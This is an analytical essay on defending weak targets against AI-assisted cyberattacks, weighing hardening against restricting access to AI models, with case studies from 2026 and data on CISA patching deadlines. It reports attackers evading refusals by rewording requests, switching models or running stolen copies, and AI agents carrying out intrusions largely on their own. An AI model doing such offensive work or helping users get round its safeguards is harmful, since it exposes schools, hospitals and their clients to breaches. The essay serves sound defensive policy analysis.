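# Hardening weak targets and restricting AI users: two strategies against AI-assisted attacks compared

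## The two strategies and how to compare them

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which the attacker uses an AI model for part of the work, such as drafting a deceptive email, writing a script, searching code for flaws or suggesting what to try next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks, citing security analyses by the AI companies. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit these capabilities to well-meaning users.

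Weak targets are organisations and devices that well-known, cheap attack methods can break into, such as school districts, small hospitals, town governments, and home routers and cameras. Unlike large companies, most cannot spend heavily on defence. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that small organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented people. Many of them were protected because nobody bothered to attack them. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, call this security through obscurity and explain that a hospital or a port authority could get by with poor defences because human attackers were scarce. This protection may fail as AI makes attacks cheaper.

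Hardening makes a target more difficult to break into or quicker to recover. Access restriction limits who can use an AI capability, and either a company or a government can impose it. An AI company may offer its most capable model only to customers it has checked. In 2026 the US government imposed, and later revoked, export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, as CyberScoop noted in July. A country can use both strategies, but the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the concern that a focus on keeping models from bad actors will draw money and political attention away from better defences. It therefore matters which strategy does more against AI-assisted attacks, and where.

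### A reused password

Suppose a school district has 6,000 pupils and two IT staff. One administrator uses the same password for an online shop and for the district's remote-access gateway, the login page through which staff reach the internal network from home. Thieves steal the shop's customers' email addresses and passwords and sell them. An attacker buys the list, picks out the addresses that belong to schools, and has a script try each password at the matching gateway. The administrator's password works, and because the account has administrator rights, the attacker can find the server with the pupil records, copy them, delete any backups within reach, encrypt the remaining data and leave a ransom note.

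AI changes who can get through the whole sequence and how often, though no step requires it. Tools for testing stolen passwords, for example, are older than today's language models. But a beginner who is past the gateway and doesn't know what to do next can now ask a model, and a skilled attacker can set AI agents to work on many districts at once.

Hardening could break the chain in several places. A different password would stop the attacker at the gateway, as would multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If the account had fewer rights, the attacker would get in but could not reach the records. A backup that is not connected to the network would not prevent the theft, but it would get the schools running again much sooner. If the attacker had come in through a vulnerability, a flaw in the gateway's software, the remedy would have been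 a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but only after somebody at the district installs it.

Access restriction limits the help attackers can get from AI. The AI company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, ban accounts that misuse it, or withhold it from people the company has not vetted. This stops a beginner who has no other help. It does much less against a skilled attacker, or against a beginner who switches to another model or to ordinary tools (substitution). Open-weight models make switching easy because anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

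### The harm equation

A simple product makes the comparison more exact:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{number of attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{loss per success}$$

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a finer version. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and they break the chance of success into the steps of an attack. If every step has to succeed, the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step:

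$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

where each term is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones worked. One good measure at one step therefore lowers the whole product, however untidy the rest of the network is.

| Factor | What AI can do | What hardening can do | What restriction can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Let beginners attack, and let one attacker handle many targets | Little directly | Leave fewer people able to attack, or to attack as often |
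| Chance of success | Write better lures, help an attacker who is stuck | Block steps with patches and login checks | Leave attackers with worse help |
| Loss per success | Bring larger victims within reach | Limit what one account can touch, speed up recovery | Little directly |

It is hard to estimate how much AI raises each factor. Murray and colleagues built nine models of attacks, from amateur phishing to top-level espionage, and compared expected yearly losses without AI, with the AI of October 2025, and with AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. The AI of 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models, most of all in amateur phishing, where AI helps collect information on victims and write personal messages. No single factor drove the increase across the nine models.

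The direction of these results deserves more trust than the amounts, which Murray and colleagues call illustrative. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms (the school example also involved ransomware, which encrypts data and extorts the victim). Language models simulating experts supplied the other estimates. Where both groups gave figures, the humans expected a far larger increase, sometimes more than ten times as large. In two scenarios, the estimated harm fell with AI, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had.

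Even without reliable numbers, the equation shows a limit on restriction that the policy debate tends to overlook. The factors multiply, so twice as many attempts, each twice as likely to succeed, cause four times the harm. Restriction can at best undo the increase that comes from AI. If AI multiplies harm by $U$, a perfect restriction removes a share of $1 - 1/U$ of the present total and leaves the harm that attackers caused without AI. Hardening has no such limit, because a second login check blocks someone using a stolen password whether or not they used AI. But somebody has to do the hardening at every district and on every router, while a restriction at one AI company covers all the world's targets on the same day.

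### The case for nonproliferation

Some advocates of restriction want more than a delay. Nonproliferation is the long-term aim of keeping a dangerous AI capability from spreading at all, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for it by analogy with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Great powers that agree on little else have cooperated to keep fissile material away from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want the same for AI that could serve as a weapon, and propose three levers:

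- Compute security: knowing where high-end AI chips are, through export licences, inspections and chips that report their own location.
- Information security: keeping a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from thieves and leakers. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them.
- AI security: safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

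They argue against relying on defence because of patch lag. Power and water systems often run software that nobody has patched for years, sometimes decades, because the system cannot be shut down, the developer has gone out of business or another component needs the old version. The defender has to close every hole because an attacker needs only one. They accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is in a better position, but they think the attacker keeps the advantage against critical infrastructure.

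Patch lag is a real problem, and not only at power stations. It is a reason to doubt that the owners of weak targets will fix them in time on their own, but it also suggests that a serious push to fix them would have plenty to fix. The argument for restricting users also depends heavily on catastrophe. Where one successful attack could black out a region, the loss is so large that even a small cut in the number of people able to try is worth a great deal. The 'problem is different with a gang that attacks one school district after another, because it makes many attempts, causes a moderate loss each time and often managed before AI. Lohn reviewed nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concluded that the field is too varied for one answer on which side AI will help.

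### Restriction as a way to buy time

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), shares most of the worry about misuse but rejects nonproliferation as the remedy. She argues that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so few can do it and governments can watch them, but matching a level of capability that somebody else has already reached gets cheaper quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues give an example in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

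Helping a beginner break into a power grid or a school district takes a fixed level of AI capability. Toner compares the situation to an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors start with a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections become more invasive and less effective. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

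On this view, restriction can only give defenders more time. Toner calls the interval between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. She supports lengthening it with limited delays before equivalent models become open to all. Better forecasting also helps, because defenders can start sooner if companies test early how much their models help beginners. She only sketches what defenders should do with the time, since she is not a cybersecurity expert. Her examples are a large campaign to prepare infrastructure operators, defensive tools that developers build with the best models before attackers have equivalents, and plans for recovery after a major attack.

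Toner acknowledges that this could fail. If AI advances very fast, several new threats may arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval, and in that case she is pessimistic about society's chances. The buffer could be too short even for a single threat if infrastructure proves too hard to overhaul or if somebody finds a technique that makes already public models much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that act against human control. Nobody has experience with that problem, and she has less faith in society's ability to adapt to it.

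The two camps may disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Toner reports that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders a head start. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, do want nonproliferation to last indefinitely.

### Adaptation and resilience

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation narrowly, as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. Adaptation can change anything except who has the AI. Climate policy makes the same distinction between cutting emissions and coping with the warming that happens anyway.

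They sort adaptive measures by the point at which each one acts, and these points match the terms of the harm equation fairly well. Their main example is spear phishing, a deceptive email written for one particular victim. Avoidance lowers the number of attempts by making misuse harder or more expensive to attempt, for instance by keeping staff names and contact details out of reach. Defence lowers the chance of success through staff training, warnings about suspicious emails and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy lowers the loss. For example, a company might keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot be sure the stolen files are real. Hardening is mostly defence and remedy. Adaptation is broader, since it also includes measures such as a credible threat of prison, which may deter an attacker without making any target stronger.

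Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restriction. They recommend staged release, in which a company opens a model to users gradually, because it gives everyone else time to adapt.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a harder line in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They urge policymakers to reject nonproliferation and prioritise resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it occurs. They argue that nonproliferation is impractical because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and criminals ignore licensing rules. They also think restriction makes the world more brittle. A defence that depends on one barrier fails all at once if somebody leaks a model's weights, and when there are few models on the market, attackers can exploit the same flaw everywhere, as the writers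 of worms did with Windows in the 2000s. Finally, they argue that automated tools for finding vulnerabilities tend to favour defenders, so restricting these tools backfires.

That last claim is least convincing for weak targets. Software developers have gained a lot from such tools because they can search their own code before attackers do. A school district has to wait for the developer's patch and may not install it promptly, or at all, which is the patch lag Hendrycks describes. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan count schools, hospitals and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. They also allow that restriction might help in the short run, though they expect it to gain a few months at most.

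In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments neglect resilience. Resilience takes legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies and action by many local bodies, whereas the executive can restrict a handful of AI companies on its own authority. They argue that governments should therefore get better at ordinary policymaking. A sceptic could conclude that, because resilience depends on things the US government does badly, a worse strategy that the government can carry out may achieve more.

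### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes using restriction to support hardening through differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to a capability than attackers get. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three approaches for AI developers, depending on how dangerous the capability is. For lower-risk capabilities, a developer promotes access as widely as possible. For medium-risk ones, it manages access by controlling distribution and giving certain defenders priority. For the highest-risk ones, it denies access by default, with exceptions for selected defenders. In the equation, attackers get worse help and defenders get better tools, and both changes lower the chance that an attack succeeds.

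The weak point of differential access is that having a model does not by itself make an organisation safer. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the idea at the institute, compare restricted access to a lockdown without a vaccine. China's "zero Covid" policy held the virus back for two years, but too few elderly people had taken the vaccines, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. To use a model that finds vulnerabilities, a hospital needs somebody to turn it into a tool that fits its systems and somebody on site to run it. Markets may be slow to provide either, because small, scattered customers do not attract security vendors. A companion memo, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, therefore calls for government grants, training and direct security services. Without such help, differential access mainly benefits organisations that are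 already fairly well defended.

### Four questions for each case

General arguments like these cannot settle how much either strategy would do for a particular school or router. Actual attacks and policies can get closer, provided each case faces the same questions:

1. What share of the harm depended on AI?
2. What would hardening have stopped?
3. What would restriction have stopped?
4. Who paid?

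Restriction could have stopped at most the share that depended on AI, and substitution reduces that further. In the school district, the share might be nearly everything if the attacker was a beginner who would have given up at the gateway, and close to nothing if the attacker was an experienced gang with its own tools. The district can rarely tell which, because it sees the break-in but not how the attacker used AI. Estimates of the share therefore depend heavily on what AI companies find in their records and choose to publish.

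The effect of hardening is easier to judge, because an investigator can find the missing patch or login check. But investigators may judge it too easily, since they know in hindsight which measure would have worked, while the two IT staff had to choose among dozens beforehand. An attacker who fails at one district may also move on to the next (displacement), in which case total harm falls by less than the harm at the hardened target. Estimates of the harm that hardening and restriction would each have prevented can also add up to more than the total harm, since either might have stopped the same attack.

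The question of who bears the burden covers prevention as well as damage. The district buys the login check, and its staff have to complete it every morning. An AI company that turns customers away loses revenue, and an honest security researcher among them loses a tool. When the pupil records leak, much of the harm falls on families who had no say over the administrator's password.

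## The FortiGate campaign of early 2026

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. FortiGates are a widely used product of the US company Fortinet. Most of what outsiders know comes from *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a report that Amazon's threat intelligence team published in February on the blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The team thinks the attacker was one person or a very small group seeking money, with low to medium technical skill and no known state backing.

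Amazon could see so much because the attacker carelessly left the attack software on a publicly accessible server, along with AI-written attack plans, victims' configuration files and the attacker's own notes. News stories such as The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says* repeat Amazon's findings, so they are not separate evidence.

### How the attacker got in

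A firewall sits between an organisation's network and the internet and controls which traffic may pass. Many FortiGates also serve as a remote-access gateway like the school district's. Administrators change the settings through a management page, which they log in to from a browser. Outsiders don't need access to this page, but some owners leave it open to the internet, perhaps because a contractor manages the device remotely.

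The attacker's software searched the internet for open management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them. Where the login required only a password, a correct guess gave the attacker control of the firewall. Amazon saw no attacks that exploited a vulnerability in the FortiGates, so the same method could work on a fully patched one.

A firewall's settings file contains staff passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker used these to get further into some of the networks. At several organisations they took over the central directory of all employee accounts and copied its passwords. They also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting data. But AWS reports no ransom demand and gives no figure for losses, so the third factor in the harm equation, the loss per success, is unknown.

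The victims seem to have had little in common except a login page open to the internet. In some places, though, the attacker got into a cluster of firewalls, and Amazon took this as a sign that the firewalls belonged to one large organisation or to a company that manages IT for others. Clients of such a company may have been harmed by a weak password that they had never seen and that only the company could have changed.

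### What AI contributed

According to AWS, the attacker relied on AI in every phase. Models wrote attack plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected chances of success. They also wrote scripts to run the mass scanning, decode the stolen settings files and sort the results. The amount of software alone would have suggested a well-funded development team. One AI service did most of this work, and the attacker turned to a second when stuck inside a network. The attacker once gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the systems that the attacker's own tools could not.

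The results were mediocre. The software broke on unusual input, and much of the effort had gone into formatting. The plans were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker could not work out why a step had failed or think of another route.

According to Amazon, an operation of this size would previously have taken a bigger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the custom software and the work inside the networks, but less convincing for the break-ins, which older password-testing tools could probably have managed. The figure of 600 firewalls therefore counts successes at the stage where ordinary tools could most easily have replaced AI. Before AI, criminals lacked the time to use all the logins they obtained. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, recalls that the thieves behind the 2016 Uber breach had over 100,000 working logins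 and used two before their arrest. The FortiGate attacker needed AI more for the work inside the networks, but also failed more often there.

### What stopped the attacker

The attacker's notes record repeated failures whenever the attacker tried anything beyond the simplest methods. The victim had patched the service or closed the port (the numbered channel through which outsiders reach a service), or the flaw did not exist in the victim's version of the operating system. The attacker had already entered one organisation's network but concluded in the notes that its most important systems were well protected and offered no way in. AWS says that the attacker gave up when faced with such defences and looked for softer targets.

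This is better evidence for hardening than most, since the attacker had no reason to overstate the victims' defences, but it has weaknesses. The attacker used AI to write reports as well as software, so the verdict on the well-protected network may have come from a model, and a more skilled intruder might have found a way in. AWS does not count the failures or say how many firewalls kept the attacker out. The case also concerns a single attacker, whom Amazon could study only because of the exposed server. An attacker who leaves notes on an open server is probably less skilled than average in other ways too, which would make basic defences look stronger than they are.

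CyberInsider describes a parallel investigation by an independent Japanese researcher, who examined over 1,400 files from an exposed server that appears to belong to the same campaign. The files showed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. This figure and Amazon's 600 come from different investigations and may not count the same thing, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable success rate.

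Amazon also sells security services, and AWS recommends several of its own products at the end of the report. The advice that matters most here does not depend on buying any of them:

- Taking the management page off the open internet would have stopped this method completely, because nobody can try passwords on a page they cannot reach.
- Multi-factor authentication would have made a guessed password useless by itself.
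- Unique, strong passwords would have defeated most of the guessing, and would have kept a password stolen from the firewall from working elsewhere in the network. In at least one case, the directory's chief administrator account had either a reused password or a weak one.
- Backups that even an administrator cannot alter would have left victims a way to recover if ransomware had followed.

Patching, often the first thing security advisers recommend, would not have helped at the firewall, though it did hinder the attacker deeper in the network. Hardening would still very probably have prevented these intrusions, using measures that existed well before 2026. It is less certain how much total harm would have fallen, because this attacker readily gave up on difficult networks and might have moved on to easier ones.

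### The same weakness in June

Amazon published its advice in February. In June, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Credential Compromise of FortiGate Devices ("FortiBleed")* (2026) warned that somebody had leaked logins for more than 70,000 FortiGates. By October, the FBI and the US Secret Service put the number of compromised devices at over 86,000 in 194 countries, according to Greig's *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* (2026). That is about 140 times Amazon's figure. The attackers encrypted the data of at least 12 organisations.

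Fortinet's explanation, in SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign*, resembles Amazon's account of the earlier campaign. The company believes that the attackers reused passwords from previous incidents and guessed others on devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Those previous incidents involved vulnerabilities in Fortinet's own login system, and patching them does not change passwords that were already stolen. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who examined logs from affected organisations, calls the company's account untrue, or at least incomplete, in *An update on FortiBleed*. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) adds that the attackers also captured logins as they passed through hijacked firewalls, so some of the stolen passwords may have been strong.

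FortiBleed is weak evidence about beginners, because the attackers included people who could do the work by hand. SOCRadar, a security company that obtained their internal files, counted more than 20 members with separate roles and linked them to two established ransomware groups. The attackers used AI heavily to write tools and look for new vulnerabilities, but a ban on AI accounts would not have removed their staff or their stolen passwords. The campaign shows that organised criminals can exploit the same weakness on a far larger scale.

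Published advice also can't be relied on to get owners to harden their devices. Tens of thousands of FortiGates were still vulnerable to stolen or guessed logins months after Amazon had explained what to do. Cleaning up after an attack takes more work than preventing it would have. The attackers created their own accounts on the firewalls, so the owner has to find and remove these as well as change the passwords, and may discover that the attackers have locked everybody else out.

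According to the files, the gang ranked its victims by revenue and labelled some "not interesting", often schools, social organisations and hospitals. Security through obscurity, as Ee and Kraprayoon describe it, still gave weak targets some protection in 2026, at least against people who had to choose how to use their working hours.

### Would refusals or a ban have helped?

AWS does not name the AI services used in the February campaign or say whether any model refused a request. CyberInsider names Claude, from Anthropic, and DeepSeek, from a Chinese company. If that is right, a ban by Anthropic would still have left the attacker with DeepSeek, which is available as an open-weight model. The attacker already divided the work between two services, so switching would have taken little effort.

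A ban from the better assistant could still have ended much of the work inside the networks, because someone who cannot repair a failed attack depends on the quality of the model far more than an expert does. Password guessing, however, would probably have continued with ordinary tools. The AI company could also have noticed a crime in progress and warned the victim when it received the request that included the victim's network layout and working passwords.

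The attacker also used a tool that no AI company controlled. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found that a server Amazon had identified was running CyberStrikeAI, a free program that combines AI with more than 100 security tools. Team Cymru, which monitors internet traffic, saw it at 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February. That is a small number, and not every user is necessarily a criminal. But the program remained in use after the campaign, and The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reported attacks with it in October.

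A case from July comes close to a direct test of refusals. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who let DeepSeek choose targets, find attack tools and start attacks without supervision. Western AI services had refused to do the offensive work, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). The refusals held, but the attacker used another model instead (substitution). It is harder to say how much the refusals hindered the attacker. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* notes that the autonomous attacks at first stalled at the targets' authentication, and Unit 42 found that the confirmed damage came from manual work. This attacker therefore had skills that the February attacker lacked.

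Restriction had the best chance of working against a novice who broke into at least 14 companies, because nearly all the harm he did depended on AI. Researchers at OALABS, a malware analysis group, recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions with two AI programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often gave only vague instructions and let Claude find the weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. Yet the two agents recorded only ten policy violations in all those sessions, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, and he could usually get an answer by rewording the request. He also ran copies of Claude that he had stolen from other people. Banning the account behind the copy he was using would have hit an innocent software developer, and the attacker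 had other stolen copies to switch to.

The OALABS researchers oppose broader refusals. Security professionals make the same requests as attackers every day, and the researchers expect stricter models to hurt defenders more than attackers, who can turn to older or more permissive models. This seems right for skilled attackers, though it is less clear for the FortiGate attacker. The safeguards failed in his case, but he might have achieved much less if effective ones had kept the model from filling the gaps in his instructions.

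AI companies may also have more influence over attackers than the DeepSeek examples suggest. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied AI logs that attackers had accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels used mostly closed models, which run on the provider's servers and which the provider can withdraw. Talos explains that it worked from records that cloud-based AI tools leave behind, so the study could easily have missed attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

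### Agents that keep trying

Much of the optimism about basic defences rests on the fact that the February attacker moved on when a standard method failed. By October, the best AI-assisted attacks no longer followed this pattern. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, while doing almost none of the work. AI agents probed each target for hours on their own. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched the attacks through an exposed copy of the hacker's AI software, and found about two dozen such copies in malicious use. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

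A study by the research organisation RAND points to the same conclusion. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans at hacking tasks and concluded that the simpler test settings had become too easy for the agents. It calls for tests against defenders who fight back, which would also show how much hardening still achieves.

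Persistence does not help an agent reach a closed management page or log in without the second factor, so the measures that would have worked in February still block that route. But the agent can cheaply look for other routes. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that researchers put the cost of the October campaign at about $5,000, which comes to less than $50 per company. At that price, an attacker has little reason to skip the schools and hospitals that the FortiBleed gang considered a waste of time.

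## Patching deadlines for US federal agencies

Fortinet's customers could ignore Amazon's advice, and evidently many did. US federal agencies, however, have had to fix certain vulnerabilities since November 2021 by deadlines that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets. Their record gives some idea of what happens when hardening is compulsory. In June 2026 CISA cut the most urgent deadlines to three days, partly because of AI.

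### From flaw to protection

Suppose somebody finds a flaw in the school district's remote-access gateway software and reports it to the developer. The developer publishes a patch with a short description of the problem. One of the two IT staff then has to notice the announcement, check whether the district's gateway runs the affected version, ideally test the patch on a spare machine, and install it when nobody needs the gateway. Until then, the district may be less safe than before the patch came out, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the patch fixes.

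AI greatly speeds up the early steps, such as searching code for flaws, but it helps much less with the later ones because it can't give the district a spare machine or a free evening. Flaws that defenders find with Anthropic's Mythos have to go through the same steps as any others. The volume of reports has also overwhelmed some of the people who receive them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites two reporting programmes that closed because of the backlog, one for the data-transfer tool cURL and the other HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty.

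A deadline for the owner acts only on testing and installation. It does nothing while no patch exists.

### The 2021 directive

A Binding Operational Directive is an order that federal civilian agencies are legally required to obey. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), these directives do not cover national security systems or certain systems of the military and intelligence agencies. Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, created the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers are already using, and gave agencies a deadline for fixing each one.

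*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) lists three conditions a flaw must meet to enter the catalog. It must have an official identifying number. CISA must have evidence that attackers have tried to exploit it, successfully or not, and a researcher's demonstration doesn't count. There must also be a remedy, since a deadline would otherwise be pointless.

The catalog is meant to save time. Researchers disclose tens of thousands of vulnerabilities every year, but CISA found that attackers were using fewer than 4% of all known ones. An agency that fixes those first should get much of the benefit for a small part of the work. At first, most deadlines were two weeks or six months, and from the spring of 2022 most were three weeks. By 2023 CISA was adding about 17 flaws a month. Anybody can read the catalog, but the deadlines are only advice for schools and private companies.

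### What the deadlines achieved

Edwards works for Bitsight, which rates other organisations' security by scanning their systems from the internet. He searched Bitsight's 2023 scans of more than a million organisations worldwide for 195 of the flaws in the catalog, about a fifth of the total. About 35% of the organisations had at least one of these flaws at some point that year.

It is awkward to measure how long repairs take, because some flaws are still open when the study ends. Leaving them out would make everybody look faster than they are. Edwards used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. The share of flaws still open after $t$ days is

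$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of flaws still open and under observation just before day $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that owners fix on that day. A flaw that drops out of view counts in $n_i$ until then and not afterwards. The median repair time is the day on which $S(t)$ falls to one half.

The median time to fix a flaw was about 175 days for those in the catalog and 621 days for others. Severity explains part of the gap, since nearly 60% of the flaws in the catalog had the top severity rating, compared with 30% of the others. But among flaws with that rating, owners fixed the ones in the catalog 2.6 times as fast. For medium-severity flaws, there was almost no difference.

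Organisations fixed only 40% of the catalog's flaws by CISA's deadline, though nearly all of them were under no obligation to meet it. Federal agencies, which are legally required to meet the deadline, were 63% more likely to do so than other organisations, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For the most severe flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations 34.2%.

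Edwards credits the directive with the agencies' better record, but nobody assigned the deadlines at random, and the agencies might have been faster anyway. Federal agencies tend to be large, they have security staff, and they already had to follow a patching directive from 2019. The 2023 scans don't measure how fast they patched before the catalog existed. The comparison could also understate the directive's effect. If companies use the catalog as a to-do list, the directive has made them faster too, which narrows the gap between them and the agencies.

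The data may also understate the share of deadlines met, which could be somewhat higher than 40%. Edwards found 16 flaws that nobody in his data ever fixed on time, but Bitsight started looking for one of these only in September 2023. By then, most of the owners who were going to patch had presumably done so, and Bitsight saw the stragglers. The mandate probably helped, but 15 points is at best a rough estimate of its effect.

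The results for weak targets are discouraging. Education and government both had high exposure and slow repairs, though the government category includes states and towns as well as federal agencies. A 2012 flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, was unusually common at schools and universities, although a patch had been available for years. Edwards suspects that nobody maintains the affected machines.

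Large organisations were more likely to have a flaw from the catalog because they have more equipment. Among those with over 50,000 employees, the chance was 85%. But large organisations repaired their flaws faster than small ones, which suggests that workload isn't the main influence on patching speed. Edwards thinks that large organisations are more likely to know what equipment they have and to have a plan for fixing it. If so, a competent person would help a small organisation more than a shorter list of flaws to fix.

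### Slower repairs in 2025

More recent figures are worse. The May 2026 edition of telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers November 2024 to October 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the 13,000 organisations in the patching data had fully fixed only 26% of the catalog's flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* notes that exploiting vulnerabilities accounted for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen logins as the most common way into a network for the first time in the study's 19 years.

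AI is unlikely to be the cause, since these data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Verizon blames the growing number of vulnerabilities. The median organisation had 16 flaws from the catalog to patch, up from 11, according to CISO Platform. Help Net Security expects AI to increase that number further.

The security company Qualys, which supplied some of Verizon's data, makes the same point with larger numbers. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* describes more than a billion repair records, in which an instance is roughly one flaw on one machine. Four weeks after CISA added a flaw to the catalog, 35% of its instances were still open, up from 27% the year before. The share still open then leveled off at 9%, or about 47 million instances that nobody seems likely to fix soon.

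Organisations closed more instances than in any earlier year, and the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. But the number of instances linked to the catalog had grown to 527 million, 7.7 times as many as four years earlier. Some of that growth may come from Qualys monitoring more machines, and the catalog itself keeps getting longer, so each organisation's workload has not necessarily grown as much. Defenders also fixed 30% more instances before CISA listed the flaw than in the previous year, but these fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total.

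The nine-day and 43-day figures measure different things. Qualys measures how long it takes to repair a single instance of a flaw, while Verizon measures how long an organisation takes to patch the flaw everywhere it occurs. If a hospital patches 90 of its 100 computers within nine days and the last one after six weeks, both figures can be right. The underlying records also differ, because Verizon included data from Tenable, another scanning company. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so the 43-day figure is the better measure of the danger, unless attackers cannot reach the last machine.

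Edwards's figure of 175 days is older than the other two but may be more realistic for weak targets. Companies like Qualys and Tenable presumably collect their records mostly from paying customers, and an organisation that pays for a scanner probably has somebody who reads the results. Bitsight scans organisations from outside, whether or not they have bought a security product.

### How fast attackers move

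Attackers are often quicker than any of this. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarizing the Qualys research, gives an average time-to-exploit of minus seven days. Analysts usually count from the day a flaw becomes public or a patch appears, so a negative number means that the attacks came first. The average is for high-profile flaws that attackers had already weaponized, and a few flaws exploited secretly for months can lower it a lot, so it does not show that attackers reach the typical flaw a week early.

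No patching deadline can protect the first victims of a secret flaw. But such a flaw is valuable, so attackers have reason to save it for valuable targets. A small hospital is probably more likely to be attacked through it weeks later, when the method is widely known and a patch has been available for some time.

CISA worries that AI will shorten the interval between a patch and the first attacks. How much this matters depends on how fast a system's owner patches. If an attack method becomes available ten days after the patch, an agency that patches on day 14 is exposed for four days, and a school district that patches on day 175 is exposed for 165. If AI lets attackers develop the method in one day, the agency's exposure more than triples, to 13 days, while the school district's grows by about 5%, to 174.

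If restriction kept the best models from attackers and gave defenders those nine days back, the agency would gain a lot and the school district hardly anything. But days of exposure are only a rough measure of harm, because AI also lets attackers try more targets each day. The school district has more to lose from that, because it is exposed for 174 days.

### The 2026 directive

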